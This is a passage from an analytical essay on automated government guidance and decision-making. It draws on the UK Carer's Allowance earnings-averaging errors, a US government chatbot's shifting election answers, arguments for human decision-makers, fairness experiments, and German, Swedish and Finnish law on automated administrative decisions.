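Faulty guidance should not be blamed for all of the debt, though. UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026) records ministers' plans for a reassessment, which began on 13 April 2026 with £75 million over three years. The DWP expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, about one for every eight cases. Many of the rest may have been over the limit however officials averaged their pay.

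The reassessment has been slow for carers. In a written answer headed *Carer's Allowance*, the minister Stephen Timms told Parliament on 19 October 2026 that the DWP already had the information it needed in the vast majority of cases and would contact people if it needed more. He gave no figure for debts cancelled so far. In some older cases the DWP may have deleted the records under data protection rules, so those carers will have to come forward through an online form. Ministers hoped to open the form in late 2026.

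The episode supports the critics in two ways. Carers planned their working lives around what the government told them, and officials followed the department's instructions instead of the regulations. The officials were themselves working from a wrong explanation, whereas defenders of the division expect them to catch one. The episode is weaker evidence about self-screening, because these carers did claim. They had debts to dispute, and those disputes eventually led to tribunal rulings, press coverage and a review. Sayce also heard of eligible carers who stopped claiming, or never started, because they feared running up a debt, but the review has no count of them.

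### Who controls the explanation

If people act on explanations, whoever writes them has some of a lawmaker's power, with fewer checks. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it binds anyone. None of the tools that Blank and Osofsky studied went through this process. An agency could change an answer without announcing it. No agency in the study published an archive of its old answers or seemed to plan one, so a person who acted on last year's answer might be unable to show what it was.

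America.gov changed its answer about the 2020 election on the day it launched, which shows how quickly this can happen. The Associated Press reporters who noticed the change had asked about several subjects on which Donald Trump has strong views. According to their report on ABC News, the site first said that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the election result. It also said that greenhouse gas emissions from human activity had caused most of the recent warming, which Trump has called a hoax, and it called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump has tried to rebrand as the Department of War. After it began refusing election questions as political, it also declined to say whether Congress had impeached Trump or a jury had convicted him of felonies, though both are matters of public record.

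The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, dates the change to the following day, 30 September. By then the site was replying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". But it still rejected the president's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever.

AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline for the Associated Press story, but the story describes the new answers without attributing them to anyone. The White House told American media only that updates would continue, to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources".

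A government can have good reasons to keep an official assistant out of arguments about elections, and declining to answer is better than giving a false answer. None of the reported changes involved answers about benefits or taxes. But the answers changed although the law and the facts had not, and people noticed because reporters kept asking the same politically sensitive questions. A small change to an answer about carers' earnings would probably get much less attention.

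### What AI adds to leaflets and helplines

One reply is that governments have always explained the law in simplified form. Osofsky wrote about simplexity in ordinary tax publications before turning to automated tools. Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, imagines the owner of a flooded pizza shop trying to work out, on the day taxes are due, whether a $6,000 plumbing repair is deductible. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell also notes that many agencies publish simplified guidance for general readers.

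Helplines can be unreliable too. The IRS first built its tax tool in 2008 for its telephone staff, because staff who relied on printed publications were giving callers inconsistent and even conflicting answers. It concluded that the tool made their answers faster and more accurate. Blank and Osofsky themselves say that automated guidance is not uniquely problematic.

Official explanations were settling some cases long before AI. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI created the problem, but it doesn't support the division between explaining and deciding, because in those cases the explanation effectively decided the outcome. It is still disputed whether AI makes this more common or more harmful.

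The clearest difference between an assistant and a telephone adviser is scale. By 2020, Emma had answered more than 35 million questions from over 11 million people, and each additional conversation costs an agency almost nothing. An adviser's mistake about a rule affects only the people who reach that adviser, but an assistant that gets the same rule wrong can mislead everyone who asks about it. The agency can correct the mistake only if it finds out, and people who have wrongly concluded that they don't qualify are unlikely to report it.

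The personal tone may matter too. Readers know that a leaflet is written for everybody and may not fit them. The Interactive Tax Assistant asks more than a dozen questions on most topics and then addresses its answer to "you", which gives the impression that it has considered everything relevant. Blank and Osofsky cite research in which people responded more strongly to messages that addressed them personally, but that research comes from marketing, so it is only indirect evidence about people claiming benefits.

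People may also have fewer places to check an answer. In 2021, IRS staff answered only 11% of calls. According to Blank and Osofsky, the Trump administration has since proposed replacing many federal workers with chatbots and similar systems.

Unlike the tools in the study, the newest assistants compose their answers instead of choosing from approved text. This could reduce simplexity. If Ruth mentions that her shifts vary, a language model can bring up averaging, which a general leaflet might leave out. But no official has checked the sentence she reads, and the pressure to be brief remains. Adding every exception isn't a solution either, since extra information about eligibility reduced claims in the Californian letter experiment.

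A more modest remedy would be for the assistant to avoid a flat "no" whenever the outcome depends on judgement or on facts it hasn't asked about. In Ruth's case, it could add that she can claim anyway and get a decision. More people would then apply without success, and officials would have more claims to process. But those people would have a refusal they could appeal, and the DWP would have a record of them.

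## The case that legitimate decisions need a human arbiter

If Ruth does claim, people who hold the third position want a human to decide whether to pay her, even if a machine would decide more accurately. They care about legitimacy, meaning whether the authority had the right to decide as it did. If it had that right, Ruth has a reason to accept the result even if she thinks it is wrong.

The usual defence of human officials is that they catch mistakes that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, found this plausible at the time but expected it to become less convincing as technology improved. The case for a human arbiter therefore needs reasons that would hold even if the machine were very accurate. Its supporters have offered four, which concern legal authority, dignity, judgement and answerability. These reasons lead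 to quite different rules about when a human must be involved.

### Authority

A public body has only the powers that the law gives it. The legislature assigns each decision to a particular office, such as the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, and only a person can hold an office. A machine is therefore not entitled to make the decision, and any determination it makes has no legal force.

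Taken literally, this reasoning would also invalidate most decisions by humans, because the Secretary of State will never see Ruth's claim. The English Court of Appeal dealt with that problem in 1943, after the government requisitioned a factory during the war from a company called Carltona. The company objected that an official had made the order instead of the minister. Lord Greene replied that "responsible officials of the department" normally exercise a minister's powers under the minister's authority. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* explains that, under the Carltona principle, the official's act is legally the minister's own and involves no delegation. The official needs no specific authorisation. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) cites a later ruling that calls the official the minister's "alter ego". The minister remains responsible for what officials do.

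It is unclear whether a computer can act for a minister in the same way. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) warns departments not to assume that it can. Legislators often did not consider automation when they wrote the powers that departments now use. Sales sees less difficulty where an official actively decides and uses AI as an aid. The doubt arises where the human only supervises the system or takes no part in individual cases.

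Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, argues that public law by default makes a human responsible for a statutory power. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, finds that the rule against delegation has become permissive over the decades but still has serious difficulty accommodating algorithms.

Even among humans, the Carltona principle has limits. In the 1970s the government detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial on an order signed by a junior minister. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of State should have considered the order personally. Daly notes in *Escape from Carltona* that the court gave weight to the seriousness of the decision, which could keep someone in custody indefinitely, although judges have disagreed about whether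 seriousness should count. If it does, some decisions require a particular person, and neither another official nor a machine could make them.

This argument is strong where a statute gives a decision to a named office and makes no provision for machines. It applies to awards as well as refusals, because either is defective if nobody had the power to make it. But the legislature can remove the objection at any time. Parliament has already done so for most British benefits through the Social Security Act 1998, which allows computers to make decisions. Anyone who thinks Parliament was wrong to allow this needs a different argument.

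### Dignity

The argument from dignity begins with the idea that law should treat people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. An authority should therefore hear that view before deciding against them. To hear it properly, the decision-maker must understand what living with the decision would be like. On this argument, only a human can understand that, so a human should decide.

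The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the best-known source for the first part of this argument. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote his description of law as a way of governing people respectfully, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". Ruth's view about averaging, for example, might be that her extra shifts follow a five-week cycle, so one busy week is a poor guide to what she earns. An authority that gave her no chance to make this case would treat her as a set of payroll figures, even if it reached the right answer.

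A hearing provides information, but Sales thinks that "being listened to by a fellow human being" is also valuable in itself, because the listener can acknowledge and empathise with what the person has been through. He also objects to systems that assume people will go on behaving as they did before, since people can break with old habits. That objection applies more to predicting fraud or reoffending than to adding up Ruth's wages.

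The argument is weakest where it moves from requiring a hearing to requiring a human. Waldron argues that people should be able to present their view, but this leaves open who or what must consider it. A human decision-maker also doesn't guarantee a hearing. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One rushes between enslaved patients and prescribes without listening or explaining anything. The other talks with free patients, learns from them and treats them only with their consent. Both doctors are human, and an official who refuses Ruth from her form alone is more like the first.

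Brennan-Marquez and Henderson offer a different reason, arguing that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be exposed to the same kind of judgement, which they call role-reversibility. A juror decides what happens to a defendant but could one day be charged with a crime and face a jury. That possibility brings a sense of "there but for the grace of god" to the decision and makes it a form of self-rule. A machine isn't exposed in this way, however well it decides. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

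The idea fits a benefits office reasonably well. A DWP official could easily end up caring for a parent and claiming Carer's Allowance, although one with a high salary or no family is less likely to than a colleague on a part-time wage. It isn't clear how far Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would take the idea outside the criminal courts. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they defend human judgement in "certain spheres" and tie it to mercy, which they consider impossible to automate even in principle. Officials have little room for mercy when awarding Carer's Allowance, since they can't pay a carer who earns over the limit. They have more when deciding whether to add a £50 penalty to a carer's debt.

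Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in another way. Suppose its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. Humans may need the threat of being judged in turn, but it might be possible to test a machine's decisions for such burdens directly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably not be satisfied, because they think the principle holds even if machines produce better outcomes on every measure. The disagreement is about whether equality between judge and judged matters for its own sake, in which case testing a machine's decisions cannot settle whether it should judge.

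Dignity is a weak reason to have a human approve an award. If Ruth asks for £86.45 a week and gets it, she can't complain that nobody listened. The argument is much stronger for refusals, penalties and demands for repayment. Even then, it might be enough for a human to hear her before the decision becomes final, rather than make it from the start.

### Judgement

Lawmakers write rules in general words and can't foresee every case, so a rule sometimes gives no clear answer, or gives one that defeats its purpose. Someone has to notice this and, where the law allows, reach a different result. If only a human can do that, decisions need human judgement.

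H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that rules have an "open texture", meaning that it is uncertain how they apply in some cases. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. If the people who wrote the rule never thought about toy cars, they didn't decide whether quiet in the park mattered more than children's play, and whoever applies the rule has to make that choice. Hart's argument shows that someone must exercise judgement, but not that it must be a human.

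Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. This is a difficulty for systems that learn from past decisions, because they work by generalising from earlier cases. But experienced officials also rely on earlier cases, and tribunals may have to follow them. If individual justice excludes all comparison, humans may not provide much of it either.

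English law already partly protects individual judgement through the rule that an authority must not fetter its discretion. Sales thinks that a system with no human oversight might breach this rule, and that humans should act as "safety-valves" in areas such as welfare and social housing. He also thinks AI is poorly suited, at least for now, to questions such as whether someone is "of good character".

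Much of this concern is about systems that apply fixed criteria or a single statistical model to everyone. A language model can read Ruth's account of her shifts, recognise that averaging might apply and set out the arguments on each side. It may do this badly, but the claim that machines can't notice unusual facts is no longer a safe reason to require a human. A better reason is that setting aside the usual result means choosing what the law should achieve, and that this choice belongs to someone with public authority. But this argument relies on authority and answerability as much as on judgement.

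The history of Carer's Allowance is also a problem for this argument, because human officials were allowed to average earnings but rarely did. An official must be able to see that the usual result is wrong, and must also have the freedom and time to depart from it.

Human judgement also varies in ways nobody wants. Tasioulas describes work by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, who call this variation noise. A judge may be harsher after their favourite football team loses, and some judges are harsher than others on average. Two carers with identical wages could likewise get different answers from different officials. Aziz Huq, an American law professor, objects that human discretion has itself done serious harm.

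Eugene Volokh, another American legal scholar, concludes that only the result matters. He would accept an AI judge if its written decisions persuaded expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. Its decisions must conform to the rules, but it need not follow them internally as a lawyer would. Tasioulas doubts that AI can deliver even the consistency its supporters promise. Consistency is a benefit, but a system could be perfectly consistent without averaging anyone's earnings.

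The argument from judgement supports human involvement where the law leaves a choice or the facts are unusual. It is not a reason for an official to subtract half of Ruth's pension contribution by hand. But it is difficult to separate the two kinds of case. A system that compared each week's earnings with £204 would treat Ruth's fifth week as a routine refusal, and no official would consider averaging. A rule that reserved human judgement for unusual cases would therefore need a reliable way to find them, including a way for claimants to say that their case is unusual.

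### Answerability

People subject to public power should be able to hold someone accountable for its use. That person must be able to explain decisions, apologise for mistakes, and be disciplined or removed from office. A machine can produce an explanation or the words of an apology, but it has no job to lose and no voters to face. A human must therefore answer for each decision.

This is persuasive, but a person can answer for a decision without making it. Under the Carltona principle, a minister answers to Parliament for thousands of decisions that other people made. An officer could similarly answer for a computer, as the Social Security Act 1998 envisages. That officer's task might be easier in one respect. Sales points out that an automated system can leave a good record for later reviewers if its designers plan for it. Answerability therefore requires a human to be in charge of every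 system, but not necessarily to decide every case.

Legitimacy requires much more than a name on the letter. Suppose Ruth's refusal letter carries the name of an official who never opened her file. If she calls him, he can't explain why the system ignored the £20 she pays her neighbour, or tell her anything else that isn't in the letter. He had no real chance to prevent the mistake, and his manager is unlikely to discipline him for following the procedure. The law also sometimes requires a decision-maker to inquire into the facts, and he made no inquiries.

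English courts have dealt with similar problems among humans. Sales cites a case in which a Home Secretary improperly gave up a power by acting as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. In another case, the House of Lords held that a Home Secretary who set the minimum time a prisoner must serve had to show "how his mind is working". A department that uses an opaque system may be unable to explain its reasoning in this way, and may be tempted to construct a justification afterwards. Sales wants courts to look closely at such justifications, especially if the official accountable for the system can't explain the system's decision.

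The different parts of answerability often fall to different people. Voters can remove the minister, who knows nothing about Ruth's neighbour, but not the caseworker, who might be able to explain why Ruth was refused. If a system makes the decision, there may be no caseworker to explain it unless the department deliberately assigns one. That is the best reason for having a human available in individual cases, at least when a claimant disputes the result.

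Putting humans in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for decisions, as the DWP's unexplained instructions on averaging show. But ministers eventually took responsibility for the faulty guidance, and it is hard to see who would do so for a system with nobody in charge.

### A right to a human decision

Some scholars and governments want to turn these concerns into an individual right. *The right to human decision* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States, China, Canada, the African Union and others have all endorsed some version of this right. In the versions it describes, a human with final authority can review important algorithmic decisions, such as those on housing loans. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which may not be enforceable.

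In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), the international lawyer Yuval Shany examines whether the idea is ready to become a human right in international law. Shany compares the justifications for it with those given for earlier additions to the list of human rights. As Shany explained in a seminar abstract, this is mainly a study of the reasons people have given, rather than a new moral theory of which rights should exist. It can show that a new right would fit an established pattern, but someone who doubts the moral case for the right could accept this and remain unconvinced.

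Shany (2025), in *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, goes on to propose a version for the age of AI in which people could opt out of fully automated decisions "when important issues are at stake" and would keep access to human oversight and human contact. Ruth could accept a fast automated decision if she preferred it, or ask for an official because her shifts vary. But she could make that choice only if she knew that a machine would otherwise decide. The choice would also be a poor one if the official took six months and the machine took a minute, since a carer who needs the money can't easily wait.

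John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher who co-hosted Shany's seminar, has also taken up the idea. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes his project to develop new or revised human rights for the age of AI, such as a right to a human decision. His work on the rule of law addresses a different question, whether AI could apply the law consistently enough to replace judges. Someone could share his doubts about that without supporting a new human right, or support the right even if AI proved consistent.

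The abstract of another University of Oxford talk gives three possible foundations for the right: human dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker thought the right could be justified, but that the justification was surprisingly complicated and that broader principles of justice might often achieve more than an individual right. Carer's Allowance suggests why, because a right to see an official would have helped few carers while officials were following faulty instructions. The carers needed the department to correct its instructions for everyone. The right would also not help people who never claim.

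### Whether people find human decisions fairer

If people see automated decisions as unfair, they may be less willing to accept them or to obey the law. Chen and colleagues tested this in two experiments with samples chosen to resemble the American population. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read about John Smith, who was denied either a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether it was possible to understand how each factor affected the result. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

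On a seven-point scale, people rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on average when an algorithm decided than when a human did. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and a process that people could follow raised it by 0.31. The gap was not clearly larger in the sentencing case, although that decision involved ten years of the defendant's life and a moral judgement about him.

They repeated the experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 people, using only the bail case. The gap was 0.58 points, and the other two effects were almost unchanged. A hearing raised fairness ratings about as much for the algorithm as for the human judge. People rated an algorithm that gave John a hearing and decided in an understandable way about as fair as a human judge who did neither.

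The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained about 29% of the gap, and beliefs about whether the decision-maker had considered all the facts explained another 27%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt able to put his case explained only 2%. This seems to count against the idea that people mainly want a sympathetic human listener. But the breakdown depends on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't check, and it leaves nearly a third of the gap unexplained. The participants were also reading about a stranger, and they might care more about being understood if the case were their own.

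A German experiment is closer to the decisions of a benefits office. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people to rate three official refusals. An asylum seeker couldn't move closer to his sister, a mother didn't get a nearby daycare place, and a student didn't get onto a master's course. Some participants saw a refusal with no reasons, while others saw one with a vague reference to the regulations, a general rule or reasons specific to the case.

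Without reasons, people rated the automated refusals about 0.58 points less fair than the human ones, again on a seven-point scale. When the letters explained what had caused the refusal in that person's case, the gap fell to 0.17. Based on the researchers' estimates, an automated refusal with such an explanation scored about 0.6 points higher than a human refusal without one. For a department that wants its decisions to be seen as fair, giving individual reasons may therefore matter more than who decides. In the daycare case, however, people still rated the human decision significantly fairer even when both letters gave individual reasons.

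Newer studies have tested decisions in which a human sees a machine's recommendation and then makes the final decision. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with a total of 7,651 participants. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the overall gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. It closed the gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In another experiment, reported in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people rated joint decisions similarly to human ones and rated AI decisions as less fair.

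### Perceived fairness and legitimacy

These results give governments a practical reason to keep humans involved, but they don't show that human involvement makes a decision legitimate. The experiments measure what people believe about a procedure, while the four arguments concern what the decision-maker is entitled and able to do. A popular decision is still unlawful if nobody had the power to make it, and Ruth may think a result unfair even if the official heard her carefully and applied the law correctly.

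People can also be satisfied with very little. In the German experiment, only a signature in the letters indicated that a human had made the decision. Telling people only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points, although it explained nothing about the case. Chen and colleagues warn that an authority could exploit such reactions by holding long hearings that never change the outcome, or by giving soothing but false explanations.

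The later study by Chen and colleagues describes a similar danger in human review, which they call "human-washing", where nominal oversight can make a flawed automated process look legitimate. A brief glance at a recommendation reassured most participants, but it would give Ruth no hearing, and the official might miss that her shifts vary and be unable to explain the refusal afterwards. Because people already rate a cursory check as fair, public opinion is unlikely to force a department to give its officials more time for each case.

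## The case for automated decisions with a human on appeal

A glance by an official adds little to a machine's decision, but it takes staff time and makes Ruth wait. People who hold the fourth position would let machines decide routine claims alone and have officials hear appeals. They compare the machine with the officials who now do the work, not with a perfect decision-maker, and those officials often disagree with one another.

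### How much depends on the official

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombian asylum applicants at the US immigration court in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Benefits decisions can also depend on who makes them. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), by the economists Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand, estimated that for about 23% of applicants to the US federal disability insurance program, the result depended on which examiner handled the file.

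Officials also make plain mistakes. State auditors in the United States recheck a random sample of food assistance cases every month. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes some of the causes of error they record, such as a caseworker entering a wage wrongly or ignoring a housing cost that the household reported. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of all benefits will have to fund part of the benefits themselves.

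A computer that reads wages straight from payroll data won't mistype them. The bigger disagreements are harder to remove by automation. An asylum judge has to decide whether a story is credible, and a disability examiner how far a bad back stops someone from working. A machine could treat all applicants alike on such questions and still be wrong about many of them. The evidence of inconsistency is strongest for decisions that involve a lot of judgement, which Germany and Finland don't let a machine make alone.

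### Whether American law leaves room for machine decisions

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that American constitutional and administrative law can accommodate decisions made by machines. It focuses mainly on machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases.

Coglianese and Lehr think that giving public power to a machine-learning system would easily pass the test courts apply when Congress delegates power to agencies. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs a precisely stated goal to work at all. Courts are more hostile to delegation to private companies, which have interests of their own. But an algorithm has no such interests, and officials choose its goal and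 can switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare it to a thermometer, which doesn't take over a food inspector's powers when the inspector uses it.

The other main objection is that a machine decision denies people due process. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, courts have weighed three things: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the cost to the government. Automation lowers the cost, so the outcome depends largely on the error rate. The Supreme Court accepted an error rate of 3.3% in *Mathews*, but there is no fixed limit. In other cases, judges have called an error rate of about 19% a slight risk and one of about 12% a high risk. Coglianese and Lehr expect that courts would accept a machine with an error rate below 5%.

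The 3.3% in *Mathews* included only decisions reversed on appeal. It left out people who accepted a wrong refusal, much as the DWP's records leave out carers who never claim. Coglianese and Lehr suggest delaying the effect of the machine's finding so that people could ask for a hearing first. This would protect claimants before they lost money and show the agency where its system goes wrong.

Their argument is weaker for welfare than for most other decisions. They concede that *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 ruling that lets welfare recipients appear before an official who wants to stop their payments, may still rule out machine decisions on state welfare benefits. They also relied partly on courts deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, which the Supreme Court stopped requiring in 2024. The federal rules that reserve some benefit decisions for civil servants apply even if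 the Constitution would allow machines to make those decisions.

An agency must also give reasons. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) thinks it could do so by explaining in general terms what a system is for and showing that tests have confirmed it works. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm needs to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. This comparison is convincing when the dispute is about a measurement. But if the DWP refused Ruth because its system ignored the £20 she pays her neighbour, she couldn't learn what had gone wrong in her case from proof that the system was right in 97% of cases. Coglianese worries instead that an automated state could lack empathy. He wants people to keep some chance to speak to a human who acknowledges their situation.

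### Judging a machine by its results

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes a test based on Volokh's view that only the result matters. A program and perhaps ten average human performers would do the same tasks, and a panel of experts would mark the results without knowing which came from the computer. If the program did at least as well as the average human, it would be good enough for the job. Volokh calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill.

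The average matters because a department can't staff a benefits office entirely with its best people. For Carer's Allowance, the program would have to match the average of ten ordinary caseworkers who have the usual time for each claim. Volokh would first have it draft decisions for humans, then let it decide alone if they kept adopting its drafts. It would always have to give reasons.

For questions of law, Volokh's experts would judge how persuasive each decision is. He argues that an expert who is persuaded by the argument for a result has concluded that the result is correct. But a fluent decision can persuade people and still be wrong, especially if they have no time to check it. Much of Ruth's claim has a right answer, so a department could compare the program's sums with the correct ones. Volokh himself would use a different test for findings of fact.

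*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) objects to judging AI decisions by their output at all, because a valid judicial decision must rest on the right kind of reasons. Even an AI system that accurately predicts how a good judge would decide does so through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The objection matters less for a program that just carries out the steps in the regulations, since those steps are the legal reasons for the result.

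In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) challenges more broadly the idea that people are owed a human decision. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and give reasons, ensure individual attention, or prevent wider harm to society, and concludes that none of these justifies a general right. On dignity, he suggests that some welfare claimants might find an impersonal system less humiliating than judgement by a powerful stranger.

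Huq's most practical point is that adding a human can increase mistakes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which worked like a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places. In a study of probation officers, overriding a scoring tool made predictions less accurate overall. These examples concern punishment and predicting reoffending, so they are only indirect evidence about benefits.

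Appeals can do similar damage. The people who appeal don't always have good cases, and may instead have more money or education. Psyche, an online magazine, gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. If some of them win, their appeals have added errors. Huq would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning a decision by a system that uses sound data, performs well in tests, and respects due process, privacy and equality. If a tool is flawed, he wants the government to repair it for everyone.

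So Huq supports automated decisions more than human appeals. Someone who wants humans to hear appeals needs a reason other than average accuracy, and a good one is that claimants notice problems nobody thought to test for. Disputes over individual debts helped expose the DWP's faulty guidance on averaging, whereas an audit that checked decisions against that guidance would have passed them. Huq accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose a faulty system, but doubts that they are the best use of scarce money.

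Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that human flaws don't justify a switch to machines. An automated system tends to rely on what it can count, which can change the nature of the decision. But they also say that humans often do badly when they review algorithmic output, which counts against having an official approve every result. Huq thinks that many tools governments now use are badly flawed, and he would keep machines away from decisions that involve moral judgement.

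### What German, Swedish and Finnish law require

Several European countries already let authorities automate decisions, within the limits of data protection law. Germany's general rule, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, took effect on 1 January 2017 as part of a reform of tax procedure, Ludwigs and Velling write. Under the text reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", which is the room an authority has to judge whether someone meets a vague condition, such as being suitable for a post.

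Section 35a therefore doesn't authorise any particular system, and a separate law has to do that. One such law, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets broadcasters send fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee. The state of Baden-Württemberg added its own section 35a in an act its parliament passed in February 2021 (Landtag Baden-Württemberg, 2021). The act also obliges authorities to consider relevant facts that a person reports if the automatic process would miss them. If Ruth wrote about her neighbour in a covering letter, an authority under this rule couldn't ignore this information just because the form had no box for it.

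The German government planned to submit a bill revising the federal act to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. A progress report by the Bundesregierung (2026) links the bill to permits that count as granted when an authority misses its deadline. These permits are also granted without an official's decision, though they result from the passage of time rather than an assessment.

Sweden's rule is much shorter. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act of 2017, in force since July 2018, lets an authority make decisions through one official, through several together, or automatically. It doesn't exclude decisions that involve discretion. The limits on automation come from every Swedish authority's duties, such as being objective and giving reasons, and from the right to appeal.

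Finland has the most detailed of the three laws. In 2019 its Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a proper legal basis, and a reform took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may now automate a decision only if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The system must follow rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law. The authority must tell people when it has automated a decision. Anyone who doesn't get what they asked for must be able to request a free review by a human.

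In a normal week, calculating Ruth's earnings takes only arithmetic, so a German authority could automate the decision if a specific law allowed it, and a Finnish authority could do so under the general rule. Averaging her fifth week is discretionary, so both countries would need an official for that part. The Swedish section would not by itself prevent a machine from making that decision.

Automation could also help carers who never claim. The Austrian parliament has published a draft law that would add fully automated procedures to the country's general procedure act. According to the draft, Austria already uses "no-stop" procedures, which start without an application, to pay family allowance and assess some employees' tax. If an authority already has the facts, a person can't lose money by wrongly concluding that they don't qualify. This would be difficult for Carer's Allowance, because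 the DWP has payroll data but no record of how many hours Ruth spends with her mother.

### Fixed rules and inferred answers

These laws mostly suit a particular kind of machine. In Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, researchers describe an approach in which a government publishes an official version of its rules that computers can apply directly. For Carer's Allowance, a small part of the code might do the following:

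1. Take the week's pay after tax and National Insurance.
2. Subtract half of the pension contribution.
3. Subtract the cost of paid care, up to the legal limit.
4. If the result is £204 or less, treat the earnings condition as met.

This code returns the same answer every time it is given the same figures. A lawyer can compare each line with the regulations, and a tester can check what happens at £204.00 and £204.01. If a line is wrong, the department can find everyone it affected. But the code can't exercise the discretion that the word "may" gives an official. Its designers have to send cases with fluctuating earnings to an official or replace the official's discretion with a fixed formula, which only someone with the power to change the law should do.

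A language model instead generates an answer from patterns it learned in training, so it might suggest averaging for Ruth even though nobody wrote code for that. But no one can list beforehand the rules it will follow, so it doesn't fit Finland's requirement that rules be fixed in advance. A small change in how Ruth describes her work could also change the result. The German law doesn't name a technology, but it excludes the open questions for which a language model would be most useful. Sweden's wording could cover a language model, though the authority would still have to explain the decision.

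Governments can combine the two by having a language model pick out the £20 from Ruth's letter and fixed code do the sum. The legal position of such a system is less clear, because only the calculation follows set rules. Models can also help to write the code. In experiments with 2024 models, the Digital Government Hub researchers found them useful for simple policies, but people still needed to check the code where the logic was complex. Today's models are much stronger. Checking is also more practical here than in individual claims, because people review the code once before it decides thousands of cases.

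Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes much further and imagines a country where a state language model called Judge.AI decides legal cases and can give people advisory opinions before they act. The system that told Ruth she qualified would also decide her claim, which would remove the gap between explaining and deciding that causes so many of her problems. But it would probably repeat its own mistakes, and nobody would catch them unless she appealed.

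### Machines that can approve but not refuse

Some governments automate favourable findings but leave refusals to officials. Canada's immigration department began using a computer system to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended it to those from other countries in 2022. The system combines rules from experienced staff with patterns from past decisions. It can find that a straightforward applicant meets the eligibility conditions, but an officer still checks for criminal or security problems before issuing a visa. Officers review all other applications, and only an officer can refuse one.

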